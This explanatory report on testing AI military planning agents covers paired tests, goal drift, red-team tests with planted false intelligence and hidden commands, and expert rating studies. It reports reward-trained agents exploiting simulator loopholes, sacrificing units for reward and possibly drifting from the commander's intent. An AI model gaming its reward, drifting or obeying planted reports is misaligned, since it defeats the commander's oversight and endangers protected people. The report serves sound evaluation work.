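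Some commands worked very well. The command for heavy units raised their share of newly built forces from zero to 100%, and a command to grow the economy raised the average number of new workers from 0.91 to 2.23. But the command to attack left the army's position almost unchanged (0.469 without it and 0.463 with it, on the researchers' scale), and the command to harass did not send more workers into the enemy's half. Yet by the end of training, the agent met the success criterion for each of these two commands about 79% of the time.

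The agent was probably already attacking and harassing enough to meet the criteria, so the commands made no difference. The measurements cover at most the first 300 time steps after each command and might miss a subtler response. The result still strongly supports using paired tests, because anyone who looked only at the success rates would have concluded that the agent obeyed all these commands about equally well.

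Leenders and colleagues could compare games closely because both games in a pair used the same random seed, the number a program uses to generate chance events. Two runs with the same seed can have the same weather and enemy patrols, at least until the agent's decisions diverge. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so the tester should control that randomness too.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, show how much this helps in a non-military setting, where an agent configured a simulated 5G network. They estimated what would have happened if an operator had made a different request, reusing the random numbers behind the agent's wording and inferring those behind the network's behaviour. Their estimates of data throughput had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they simply reran everything. A tester who owns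 the simulator has an easier job because the random seed is already recorded.

Even with the same seed, the two battles soon stop being comparable. If the agent waits at 05:20 in one run and attacks in the other, by 07:00 it faces different enemies in different places. The tester should therefore compare the first decision that the changed words ought to affect, and treat later differences as consequences of that decision.

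The tester also needs to know how much the agent's behaviour varies when the order stays the same. Suppose the agent reads the identical order twice, with only its own random choices differing, and changes which bridge it attacks first in 11 pairs out of 50. If it does so in 12 pairs out of 50 when the order is reworded, the rewording explains little of the switching. A commander would still want to know that the agent is inconsistent.

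### Initiative and drift

Paired tests work best on decisions the tester can foresee. It is harder to judge an agent that changes its priorities mid-run without being told to.

Suppose that at 04:40 a drone reports enemy tanks moving towards the southern bridge. The agent takes the engineers off the northern bridge, where they were clearing charges, and sends them south to lay mines. This could be legitimate initiative, since losing the southern bridge would also stop the division from crossing. But the agent could equally have drifted, after four hours of messages about enemy tanks, into trying to destroy tanks wherever it finds them, with little regard for the bridges. The order to the engineers and the movement on the map would be the same in both cases.

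Richard and colleagues survey the records that could help to tell the two apart. For the decision at 04:40, the tester would want:

- every report the agent had received by then, with its source and time of arrival;
- the notes in its memory, each labelled as an observation, an officer's instruction or the agent's own inference;
- the exact wording of the intent that the agent was working from, which may by then be a summary of a summary;
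- the tools it used, the orders it sent and any options it considered and dropped;
- the random seeds and the responses from outside systems, so that the tester can replay the moment.

The labels on memory matter because an agent may guess at 02:00 that the enemy will counter-attack in the south and by 04:40 treat that guess as a report. The labels must be attached when the agent writes each note, because they are very difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The file should also include the agent's stated reasons, but these are weak evidence because a model can write a sensible justification for a decision it reached in another way.

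Records show what information the agent had when it made a decision, but not which item caused the decision. To find out, the tester replays the moment with one item changed, for example with the drone report removed. If the agent then leaves the engineers in the north, the report made the difference. If it still sends them south, the tester can restore the report and either remove the 02:00 guess from the agent's memory or replace the agent's summary of the intent with the commander's original paragraph. The tester needs to repeat each replay several times, because a single changed decision could be chance.

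Another useful test is to remove the reason for the change. At 05:00 a second drone reports that the tanks have turned away. An agent that moved the engineers to protect the crossing should now send them back to the charges. If it keeps them laying mines, or sends them after the tanks, its goal has probably shifted.

None of this shows whether the commander would have approved the original decision, so the commander has to review the case with the information the agent had at 04:40 and without the outcome. If the drone report was genuine, the agent may still have got the priorities wrong, perhaps because the commander considers the charges more urgent than any tank. The replay then suggests that the agent misread the intent. If the report was false, the agent may have done exactly what the commander would have wanted, and the tester should look at how it checks its sources.

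### Interpretive Alignment Testing

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a formal version of such a test for armed forces to run before deploying an agent. In Interpretive Alignment Testing, a panel of military operators writes realistic instructions and documents what each one means. A red team, which plays the adversary, then prepares misleading information to accompany each instruction, such as false intelligence, faked sensor data or commands hidden in a document. The agent receives every instruction both with and without the misleading information. Evaluators use the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning to infer how it interpreted each instruction, then compare that with the meaning the panel documented.

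The result is the Interpretive Alignment Score:

$$\text{IAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

*N* is the number of instructions, and *dᵢ* is the distance between the intended and actual interpretation of instruction *i*, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete mismatch). The agency buying the system sets a minimum score, and a system that scores below it does not enter service.

The manipulated surroundings are the most valuable part of the proposal, because an enemy will try to influence an agent that reads reports. In the bridge example, the red team might plant a message that the hospital has been evacuated. The commander's limit stands until the commander lifts it, so an agent that starts shelling has failed, even though its reasoning from the message makes sense.

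Because the score is an average, it can hide a serious misreading. An agent that interprets 19 instructions perfectly and reads the twentieth as permission to shell the hospital scores 0.95. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing start with that same score, which counts as normal. The score triggers an alert only below 0.7, so an agent given 20 instructions could completely misread six without triggering it. Testers who use the score should also publish the worst results and count any broken restriction as a failure, whatever the average.

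Nobody appears to have tried the method on a real agent. The drone mission is a worked example with made-up values, and Sahoo says the measures still need calibrating against experiments. The distance function, which is the hardest part, is also undecided. Someone would have to decide whether arriving an hour late is further from the intended meaning than losing a bridge, which is the same weighting problem as in the specification.

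### What the published experiments measured

Public evidence on complete planning systems is limited. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* attributes this to security rules and commercial secrecy. Three lines of published work give detailed results, but in all three the score measured success in battle much more directly than whether the agent followed the commander's intent.

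The oldest example is the U.S. Army's 2021 work on reward-trained commanders. Goecks and colleagues built a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a blue force crosses a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, and attacks a red force on the far side. In the *StarCraft II* version, the agent gained 10 points each time a blue unit crossed the wadi or a red unit was destroyed, and lost 10 each time a blue unit retreated across it or was destroyed. After training on 8,000 simulated battles, the agent fought 100 test battles. It scored slightly higher and lost fewer units than a human player who fought ten.

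In the military simulator OpSim, Goecks and colleagues compared a trained agent with a rule-based commander that military experts designed from doctrine. The trained agent cut average blue losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with its armour and infantry companies and keeping vulnerable units out of contact. The agent never received a statement of intent, but the researchers suggested that designers could add reward terms based on one.

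*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used the same scenario to test a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model received a mission statement, a description of the terrain, a list of units and extracts from doctrine, and within seconds it returned a plan with one command for each unit. Goecks and Waytowich scored the plans with the same points for crossings and losses, and compared the scores with those of earlier reward-trained agents and of a human expert who played 15 games using a mouse and keyboard.

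The plans made from text alone outscored all the earlier agents on average. The best version, which also received a map image and human feedback, came within 3.4% of the expert's mean score. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. This may be because each unit followed its opening command for the whole battle, while the expert and the trained agents could adjust their commands continuously.

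In this experiment, the commander's intent was given to the model as feedback, which was the same two messages each time. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other told it to hold a named bridge with the scout unit alone and to send the remaining ground forces against the enemy artillery in two groups. The new plans complied. This is better evidence that the system followed instructions than that it followed the commander's intent, which is what Goecks and Waytowich took it to show. Both messages prescribe a method, so the model never had to work out what the commander would want in a situation the messages did not cover.

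According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT has since moved from a video game to the Army's largest experiment exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, where leaders could direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, still calls communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. The announcement contains no test results.

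IFPV, from May 2026, splits the planning among several language-model agents that find routes, assess them and coordinate the aircraft. Huang and colleagues tested it in a two-dimensional simulator called ACTS, in which bombers and fighters attack a command centre behind layers of air defence. Against a simple opponent, IFPV succeeded in 86% of runs and lost an average of 1.33 aircraft, compared with 72% and 2.28 aircraft when a single language model wrote the plan in one step. The paper's headline gain of 19.4% is the relative increase in success rate, equivalent to 14 percentage points. Against an opponent that predicted movements, IFPV's planner succeeded in 61% of runs, and the best rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 49%.

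IFPV's planner receives the commander's intent as text, but each plan is scored only on whether it destroyed the command centre, with points deducted for losses, ammunition used and any departure from the planned flight path. If the commander had also wanted the aircraft to stay away from a town, a plan that flew over it would lose no points.

COA-GPT and IFPV both fix the plan before the battle starts and carry it out unchanged. This allows a clean comparison of plans, but it excludes situations in which the plan no longer fits events. The reward-trained agents made decisions throughout the battle, but had no intent to follow. None of the three experiments can therefore show whether an AI commander uses its initiative well or drifts from the intent.

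### Simulator loopholes and sacrificed units

The reward-trained agents did show two faults that testers should look for in any AI commander. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that an agent had learned to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The simulator allowed this and the score went up, so the agent received no signal that it was cheating. The researchers say that such tricks often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone closely examines the trained agent's behaviour.

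Testers can start with the best runs, because a loophole usually shows up as a result that is too good. If tanks reach the far bank at 03:50, before the brigade holds either bridge, somebody should watch that run on a map. A separate program can check every log against physical limits the simulator should enforce, such as speed on each type of ground, fuel, ammunition and lines of sight. This program should not share code with the simulator, or it may contain the same mistakes. Once testers suspect a loophole, they can close it and run the same situations again. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 40% when the river becomes properly impassable, the agent was relying on the loophole. Running the plan in a second simulator helps reveal loopholes that nobody has thought of.

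The other fault is that the agent sacrifices units whenever that raises the final reward. In TigerClaw, a unit that crosses the wadi, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed earns 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points, while a unit that stays at home earns nothing, so the agent gains by sacrificing the unit. In OpSim, the agent lost one point for each friendly unit destroyed and 0.01 points for each kilometre from the goal at every time step. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, ten steps at 10 kilometres from the goal lowered the score as much as losing a unit. Goecks and colleagues penalised losses, but found it difficult to balance the penalty against the other goals.

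A tester can work out these exchange rates before any run and show them to the commander, who may be shocked. The tester can then build situations in which sacrifice is tempting but unnecessary. In the bridge example, the agent might be able to open the southern crossing by 05:30 if it sends one company forward as bait, or by 05:55 with a smoke screen and hardly any losses. Both meet the deadline, so an agent that repeatedly chooses the bait puts too little value on its soldiers. Average losses can hide this. The OpSim agent lost only 0.4 units per battle, but an agent with a low average could still sacrifice a unit in the few situations where doing so gives it an advantage.

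Losses alone do not prove a fault, because commanders sometimes accept heavy casualties for an important objective. The bridge order doesn't mention casualties, so the tester should ask the commander about the bait case and add the answer to the specification.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 200 independent runs of the bridge mission without once breaking the hospital limit. The true breach rate may still be above zero, since a rare fault can easily fail to appear in 200 attempts. If the rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

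$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

So the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or roughly one mission in 67. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs. A single breach in 200 runs raises it to about 2.35%.

Only runs in which the agent had an opportunity to break the restriction should count. Leenders and colleagues apply a similar rule to their success rates, leaving out any period in which the agent had no valid chance to show the behaviour. If the enemy came near the hospital in 60 of the 200 runs, only those 60 test the hospital limit, and the highest plausible violation rate rises to about 4.9%.

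The tester must also say whether a rate applies to a mission or to a decision. A 1% risk sounds small, but if the agent makes ten independent decisions in a mission, each with a 1% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is:

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

That is about 9.6% per mission. A tester who examined 200 isolated decisions and found no breach could rule out only breach rates above 1.5% per decision. At that rate, almost 14% of ten-decision missions would still contain a breach. Whole missions are therefore better evidence than isolated decisions, although they take longer to run.

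Decisions within a mission are rarely independent. If the agent misreads the hospital limit at midnight, it may break the limit every time the question arises. In the extreme case, all ten decisions go wrong together in 1% of missions and none go wrong in the other 99%. The risk of a breach per mission is then 1%, instead of 9.6% if the decisions were independent, but each bad mission contains ten breaches. The risk can also grow during a mission. For example, an agent may fire near the hospital once, store this in its memory as accepted practice and do it again.

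Runs can also depend on each other, and then 200 of them contain less information than the formula assumes. This happens when the agent carries its memory from one run to the next, when the tester repeats a seed, or when many runs use the same plan. Goecks and Waytowich, for example, generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. As they point out, *StarCraft II* is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation came from differences between the plans. Fifty such runs are closer to five observations than to fifty. If breaches depended entirely on the plan, a true breach rate of up to 45% would still be plausible after five plans without a breach.

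Most cases fall somewhere in between. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per plan and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same plan, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With ten plans, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 runs are worth about 69 independent ones, and the plausible breach rate rises from 1.5% to about 4.3%. A tester can avoid much of this loss by having the agent write a new plan for every run, clearing its memory and using a new seed. (Paired tests share a seed on purpose, so each pair counts as one observation.)

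More runs do not help with a misreading caused by the order's wording. If a phrase leads the agent to believe that mortars do not count as artillery, it may make the same mistake in every run where the question comes up, and 200 runs where it never comes up won't reveal the mistake. A breach rate also may not hold against a real enemy, because it applies to the mix of situations that the tester chose. An enemy who learns that the agent hesitates near hospitals, or that it doesn't, will create that situation as often as possible. The tester should report a separate rate for each kind of situation, so that a good average doesn't hide a dangerous kind.

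## Getting reliable judgements from military experts

A program can count the shells that land near a hospital, but judging whether an AI commander was right to take engineers off a bridge at a particular moment requires people who know river crossings. These experts disagree, sometimes so much that a test's result depends on who sat on the panel, so the tester has to measure how much the experts agree as well as how well the AI commander performs.

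### Four jobs for several people

Experts help to set the standard the agent has to meet, choose the test situations, rate what the agent does and explain why it failed. The brigade commander has the final say on the standard, because only the commander knows what the intent meant, but some parts need other expertise, such as a military lawyer's knowledge of what the law of war requires around a hospital. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 test scenarios from conflicts fought since 1945, and experts in military law annotated each one twice. Testers should follow the researchers in scoring separately whether a language model names the legal limits on its options and whether the action it recommends keeps to them.

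If one experienced officer does all four jobs, as a project short of money will be tempted to allow, the same blind spot affects the whole test. An officer who forgets that a retreating enemy fixes explosive charges to bridges will leave the charges out of the standard, choose no situation in which they matter and approve a plan that ignores them. An officer who chose the situations also knows what traps they contain, and may rate the agent mainly on whether it spotted them. An officer who has approved a plan also has a reason to explain away its failure.

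At a minimum, the raters should not be the people who wrote the standard or picked the situations. The raters can help explain failures once the tester has locked their ratings.

### A rating study for the bridges

The tester collects 40 written plans for 20 variants of the bridge operation, half from the agent and half from human staffs, and recruits five raters. At 20 minutes a plan, each rater needs more than 13 hours to rate all 40.

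All five experts should have planned an opposed river crossing, at least in exercises. Two should be combat engineers, because an infantry officer may not know how long it takes to clear charges, and the tester needs at least two engineers to find out whether engineers agree. In practice, testers often take whoever is free. Simon Goerger, then an Army officer at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, listed availability among the usual grounds for choosing experts in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, and noted that testers seldom train them. He supported a proposal to certify experts who have formal education in the subject, practical experience of it and some familiarity with simulations. Familiarity with simulations matters because an officer who has never used one may mark down the crude symbols on the screen instead of the decisions behind them.

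The developer should not choose the raters, pay them according to the result or outrank them, but full independence is hard to find in a small field. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on planners as graders. It tested language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, which is also part of the team behind the Thunderforge planning system. The scenarios, marking scheme and all the graded answers are public, so outsiders can at least mark the answers again.

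The raters work from a rubric, a list of questions that everyone answers about every plan. It should come from the specification and the commander's worked cases, because raters left to their own idea of a good plan will each apply a different one. MA-Bench is a good model here. Its experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for ten invented crises. Each item covers one claim, cites the document or doctrine behind it and lets a grader decide from the submitted text alone. A directive to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" became two items, since a staff might do one without the other. For the bridges, part of the rubric might read:

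| Question | What counts as yes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan protect the engineers while they clear the charges? | It names a covering unit at each bridge | Inferred task, confirmed in the back brief |
| Can a reserve reach either bridge before noon? | It names the unit and the route | Task: hold the bridges until noon |
| Does the plan cover the loss of one bridge? | It shifts the main effort to the other | The commander's worked case |
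| Does it treat an unconfirmed report that the hospital is empty as fact? | It ignores or shrinks the 500-metre limit because of the report | Restriction |

A yes to the last question is a bad result, and the form has to make that obvious. In MA-Bench, a "pass" on this kind of item meant that the mistake was present. Graders agreed less on these items, and in their notes they blamed the confusing wording. The researchers had to correct 13 reversed items.

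MA-Bench gives desirable items a weight of 9, 5 or 2 and mistakes a weight of −5 or −9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the −9 items as mistakes that partial credit must not offset, but their formula does offset them. With three desirable items worth 9, 5 and 2, an answer that satisfies all three and makes a −9 mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44. An answer that makes no mistakes and misses only the 9-point item gets the same score. MA-Bench also counts critical mistakes separately. The tester should count breaches of restrictions separately too, and leave them out of the sum.

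The form should end with one question about the whole plan: *If you commanded this brigade, would you approve it?* A plan can satisfy every item and still be poor, perhaps because its parts don't fit together. MA-Bench has no overall expert rating, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept that without one they can't show that a higher score means a better analysis.

Raters should not know whether a human or an AI wrote a plan. Length and style can reveal the author even when the name is removed, because a language model may write 3,000 tidy words where a human staff writes 900 words full of abbreviations. Someone outside the panel should therefore put every plan into the same template, with the same headings and maximum length. At the end, the tester asks each rater to guess who wrote each plan. If the guesses are right about half the time, the raters could not tell the difference. If they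 are right 80% of the time, the tester should report this beside the results. Some raters watch a recorded run instead of reading a plan, and a decision looks worse to them if they have seen it end badly. To prevent this, the tester can stop the recording at the decision and show only what the agent knew at that point.

Each rater then works alone and submits the ratings before anyone discusses them. This matters more in an army than in most professions, because a captain who has heard a colonel praise a plan is unlikely to fail it. Raters may change their answers after the discussion, but the tester also keeps the original ratings to measure how far the experts agreed, since the revised ones may reflect only who argued best.

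For every failed item, the rater quotes the relevant part of the plan, or notes what is missing, and gives a reason. Without reasons, a tester can't tell an expert who missed a paragraph from one who read it and objected. A rater's reason is good evidence of what the rater noticed in the plan, but weaker evidence of why the rater disliked it. Goerger recalls that behavioural psychologists in the 1920s turned away from asking experts to explain their own actions, because the experts often found justifications for things they had done by instinct.

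### What happened when 182 officers watched the same soldiers

In the largest military study of this problem, *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004) recruited 182 lieutenants and captains from the infantry captains' course at Fort Benning. The officers watched simulated soldiers attack and defend a model of the post's urban training village. They rated the soldiers on 159 questions, using forms adapted from the Army's checklist for real platoons.

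On 50 of the 159 questions, or 31%, the officers' answers were too scattered for the researchers to call them consistent. Goerger and colleagues also looked for four patterns that they defined as bias, and 97 officers, or 53%, showed at least one:

| Pattern | How the researchers recognized it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bias | No definite answer to 20% or more of the questions | 23 |
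| Anchoring bias | After an early verdict, the same verdict on over 90% of the remaining questions, despite mixed evidence | 30 |
| Confirmation bias | Overall verdicts that did not follow from the officer's own ratings of the parts | 55 |
| Contrast bias | A swing from lenient to harsh ratings, or the reverse, partway through | 5 |

These definitions count some reasonable behaviour as bias. One officer answered only 16 questions and commented that the simulation did not provide enough information to judge the rest. This was counted as bias, although the comment is useful to a tester. An officer whose overall rating differs from the average of the parts may think, correctly, that one part matters more. The 53% therefore measures suspicious rating patterns, and the share of officers who judged badly could be much lower.

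The officers all watched the same simulated soldiers, but the rating scale made a large difference to their judgements. Some could only pass or fail each behaviour, and others used five or seven points. Goerger and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which anything below 0.5 was a fail. On the four overall questions, the pass-or-fail groups averaged between 0.78 and 0.94, and the other groups between 0.43 and 0.70. A developer who could choose the rating scale after a pilot study could probably determine whether the simulation passed.

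Pass-or-fail scales gave more consistent and accurate ratings for whole tasks and scenarios, while seven-point scales worked better for the small steps within a task. "Accurate" here means close to an answer key, which is itself somebody's judgement. The researchers suggest writing a description beside each point on the scale, so that all raters interpret a 3 the same way. In the bridge study, "the plan covers the engineers at one bridge but not the other" would be a better label than "fair".

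When the researchers removed the 97 officers, the average distance from the answer key fell by about half. Almost every group's average also rose, and six averages changed from fail to pass. Dropping unreliable raters may be right, but a tester who decides whom to drop after seeing the scores can change the result. Testers have to write down the exclusion rule before they collect any ratings, and they should report the result with and without the excluded raters.

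Goerger and colleagues also told some officers that they were watching real soldiers' movements and others that they were watching a simulation. This label made no significant difference to how many officers showed a bias, but it did affect how close their overall verdicts came to the key. That supports hiding the source of a plan from the experts who judge it. However, the officers were judging small units in close combat, and the label distinguished real from simulated soldiers rather than human from AI planners.

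### Why a plan that looks right can still be bad

Even a perfectly consistent panel can judge only what it sees. Goerger objects that face validity rests on a few visible actions in a few situations. Small changes in the starting conditions can produce quite different behaviour. Testers leave validation until the end of a project and usually run out of money before they can cover these variations, so they cut back on experts and runs. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, likewise called such validation difficult, costly and rarely done well.

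Language models add to the problem because their plans read well. MA-Bench found that around 60% of the requirements a model failed to meet were simply omitted, and only about 2% involved wrong or unsupported statements. These shares are approximate because a language model did the grading and a keyword search sorted the failures. In one scenario, the documents named seven governments that had offered help. One model's answer cited the right paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". That phrase is accurate, but it doesn't tell an officer which embassies to call. An expert who checks a plan only for errors will miss this kind of omission, which is another reason to use a rubric that lists what the plan must contain.

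Experts can also help assess the reasoning behind an agent's behaviour. Goerger recommended cognitive task analysis, a detailed study of what people attend to and decide while doing a task. For the bridges, the tester could ask experienced officers what they check before sending the first tank across. They might mention the charges, the load the span can carry and enemy guns on the far bank. If the agent's log shows that it sent the tank without looking up any of these, it crossed safely by luck, even if the crossing looked professional on the map.

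### Agreement beyond chance

Five raters and 40 plans produce many pairs of verdicts, and the obvious summary is the percentage on which two raters agree. This figure can be very misleading. Take two experts who each accept 90 plans out of 100 and give the same verdict on 84:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert accepts** | 82 | 8 |
| **First expert rejects** | 8 | 2 |

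Agreement of 84% sounds good. But two people who accepted 90% of plans at random, without reading them, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts actually used:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) lists the usual labels: below 0.2 is "slight", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial".

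The table shows that both experts rejected only two of the 18 plans that at least one of them rejected. They agree that most plans are fine but rarely agree on which ones are bad, which is what the test needed to find out.

Kappa (κ) tends to drop when bad plans are rare, even if the experts are just as careful. If each expert had accepted half the plans and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been only 50% and κ would have been 0.68. κ is also unstable when bad plans are rare. If both experts had rejected five of the plans instead of two, with each still accepting 90, κ would have jumped to 0.44. A tester should therefore include plenty of doubtful plans in the sample and report the whole table alongside κ.

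The number of plans that fail also depends on how the tester combines verdicts. If one rejection is enough to fail a plan, 18 fail, compared with two if two rejections are needed. When experts are judging whether a plan breaches a restriction, a single rejection with a sound reason should trigger an investigation, because the other expert may have missed the breach. For matters of quality, a majority of the panel is a fairer rule.

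MA-Bench gives the best recent figures on how much real planners agree. Four people with formal education in joint military planning separately judged the same 190 items, 19 for each of ten analyses written by language models. Their agreement was moderate, with a κ of 0.42 on a version of the statistic for more than two raters. Agreement between pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, and the panel split two against two on 26 items. The task was fairly easy, because the planners had a detailed rubric that included the correct answer and only had to decide whether a text met the stated condition. They did not read the scenario documents or judge whether the analysis was any good. Officers who rate whole plans without such a rubric may well agree less.

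Experts in some other professions give less reliable ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first trained together for 90 minutes, and they did not know which model wrote which answer. A single rater's reliability was 0.27, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from real differences between the answers. Disagreement was among the highest for answers about suicide and self-harm and answers to people having hallucinations.

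Averaging several raters helps. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.27, reliability is 0.53 with three raters and 0.65 with five. Nine raters are needed to pass 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability. A tester can estimate *r* from a small pilot and use this formula to decide how many officers to recruit.

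But the formula assumes that raters differ by chance around a common standard, and the psychiatrists used different standards. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 for "boundaries" because almost none reminded the user that an AI had written them. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The average of their ratings represents neither view, and adding more raters would only produce a steadier average of the same mixture.

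### When both experts are right

Military disagreements can have the same cause. Suppose a plan keeps a third of the brigade on the near bank as a reserve. One rater fails it because the far bank is too weak to withstand a counter-attack at dawn. Another passes it because the reserve can go to whichever bridge needs it. In discussion, they may find that the first rater misread the map, which settles the matter, or that "defend the crossing" was ambiguous, in which case the tester rewrites the item. If neither is true, the two officers accept different risks. The commander can choose which risk to accept, and if the commander has no preference, the agent should pass whichever risk it takes.

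The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme called In the Moment for difficult decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes these as decisions where trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, argued that fixed risk values would not work for the military because the commander's intent changes between scenarios.

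DARPA borrowed its first idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that radiologists draw. If the program's outlines stay within that range over many trials, they treat it as comparable to a human. A tester could do the same for the bridges by asking ten officers how much of the brigade to hold in reserve. If their answers run from 15% to 35%, an agent that holds back 60% is outside the range.

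This test is sensible for a single quantity but weaker for a whole plan. An agent could follow a bold officer on the reserve and a cautious one on timing, stay within the range on both, and still produce a plan that none of the ten would accept. The range also has no effect on restrictions, so a limit on shelling around the hospital applies even if three of the ten officers would shell there.

The programme's second idea was to measure how a particular person decides and make the AI decide in the same way. Researchers began with medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents scenarios in which each possible answer shows a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. A person's choices over many scenarios give a profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses similar profiles, in which each attribute has a value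 from 0 to 1. A language model estimates each option's values, and a separate calculation picks the option nearest to the chosen profile. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, a company that developed such systems for DARPA, also describes using a language model to score the options and a separate calculation to make the choice.

For the bridges, imagine a profile with two attributes, caution about losses and readiness to leave the plan. At 05:20 the engineers need another hour. Waiting for them might score 0.9 for caution and 0.2 for leaving the plan, and sending a company across in boats 0.5 and 0.9. For a commander with a profile of 0.8 and 0.3, the straight-line distances are:

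$$\text{wait: } \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14 \qquad \text{boats: } \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.67$$

The AI waits. For a commander with a profile of 0.4 and 0.9, the distances are 0.86 and 0.10, so it sends the boats. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the choice depends on the language model's estimates. If the model underestimates the danger of sending the boats, the AI will offer the cautious commander a reckless plan with a good score.

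### What alignment with one person achieved

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the programme's results with military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed 64. They measured four attributes:

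- how far a medic gives less priority to patients who caused the situation;
- how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit;
- how much weight a medic gives to personal safety;
- whether a medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one. One AI matched the participant's profile closely, another matched it poorly, and a baseline AI had no profile to follow. Trust was positively correlated with alignment, at 0.22 when the researchers varied one attribute and 0.23 when they varied several. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one in 85% of cases.

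The correlation of 0.22 is much the weaker result. It means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so other things mattered far more. The 85% is impressive, but participants had to choose between two AIs and could not answer "neither" or ask for a colleague, so it doesn't mean that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025 but has announced no figures. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI.

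People may also trust an AI that makes wrong decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and contrasts this with technical measures such as error rates. People are naturally willing to delegate to someone who decides as they do, even someone who makes the same mistakes. A commander who always underestimates enemy artillery will probably trust an AI that does the same. The triage attributes carry this danger too, because the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic's preference for the home unit may do no harm when two patients are equally wounded, but an AI that copied it when the other patient was worse hurt would break the law.

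Evidence from triage also transfers poorly to manoeuvre. A medic chooses among a few patients, whereas a brigade commander makes linked decisions for hours against an enemy who tries to exploit the commander's habits. If the AI copies its commander faithfully, an enemy who has studied the commander can predict the AI too. McVay and colleagues found that the attribute tests predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which medics treated and evacuated patients. This is useful evidence that the profile reflects more than answers on a form, but the exercise covered only triage. The programme has since moved to cyber defence, which does involve an opponent. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim of this phase as delegation without a human supervising each decision, and Kitware gives a target of raising the share of delegated decisions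 from 60% to 85%. A programme could meet that target without making better decisions, so a buyer should ask for error rates as well.

An armed force that wants to align an AI with one commander should give the commander's intent priority over the commander's profile. The profile records how the commander usually decides, while the intent sets out what this operation needs, and the two can conflict. A habitually cautious commander may write "I would rather lose a bridge than be late" because the division's whole attack depends on timing. An agent that follows the profile will wait for the engineers at 05:20 and so disobey a clear order. The agent should therefore first discard every plan that breaks a restriction or fails the intent, and use the profile only to choose among the rest.

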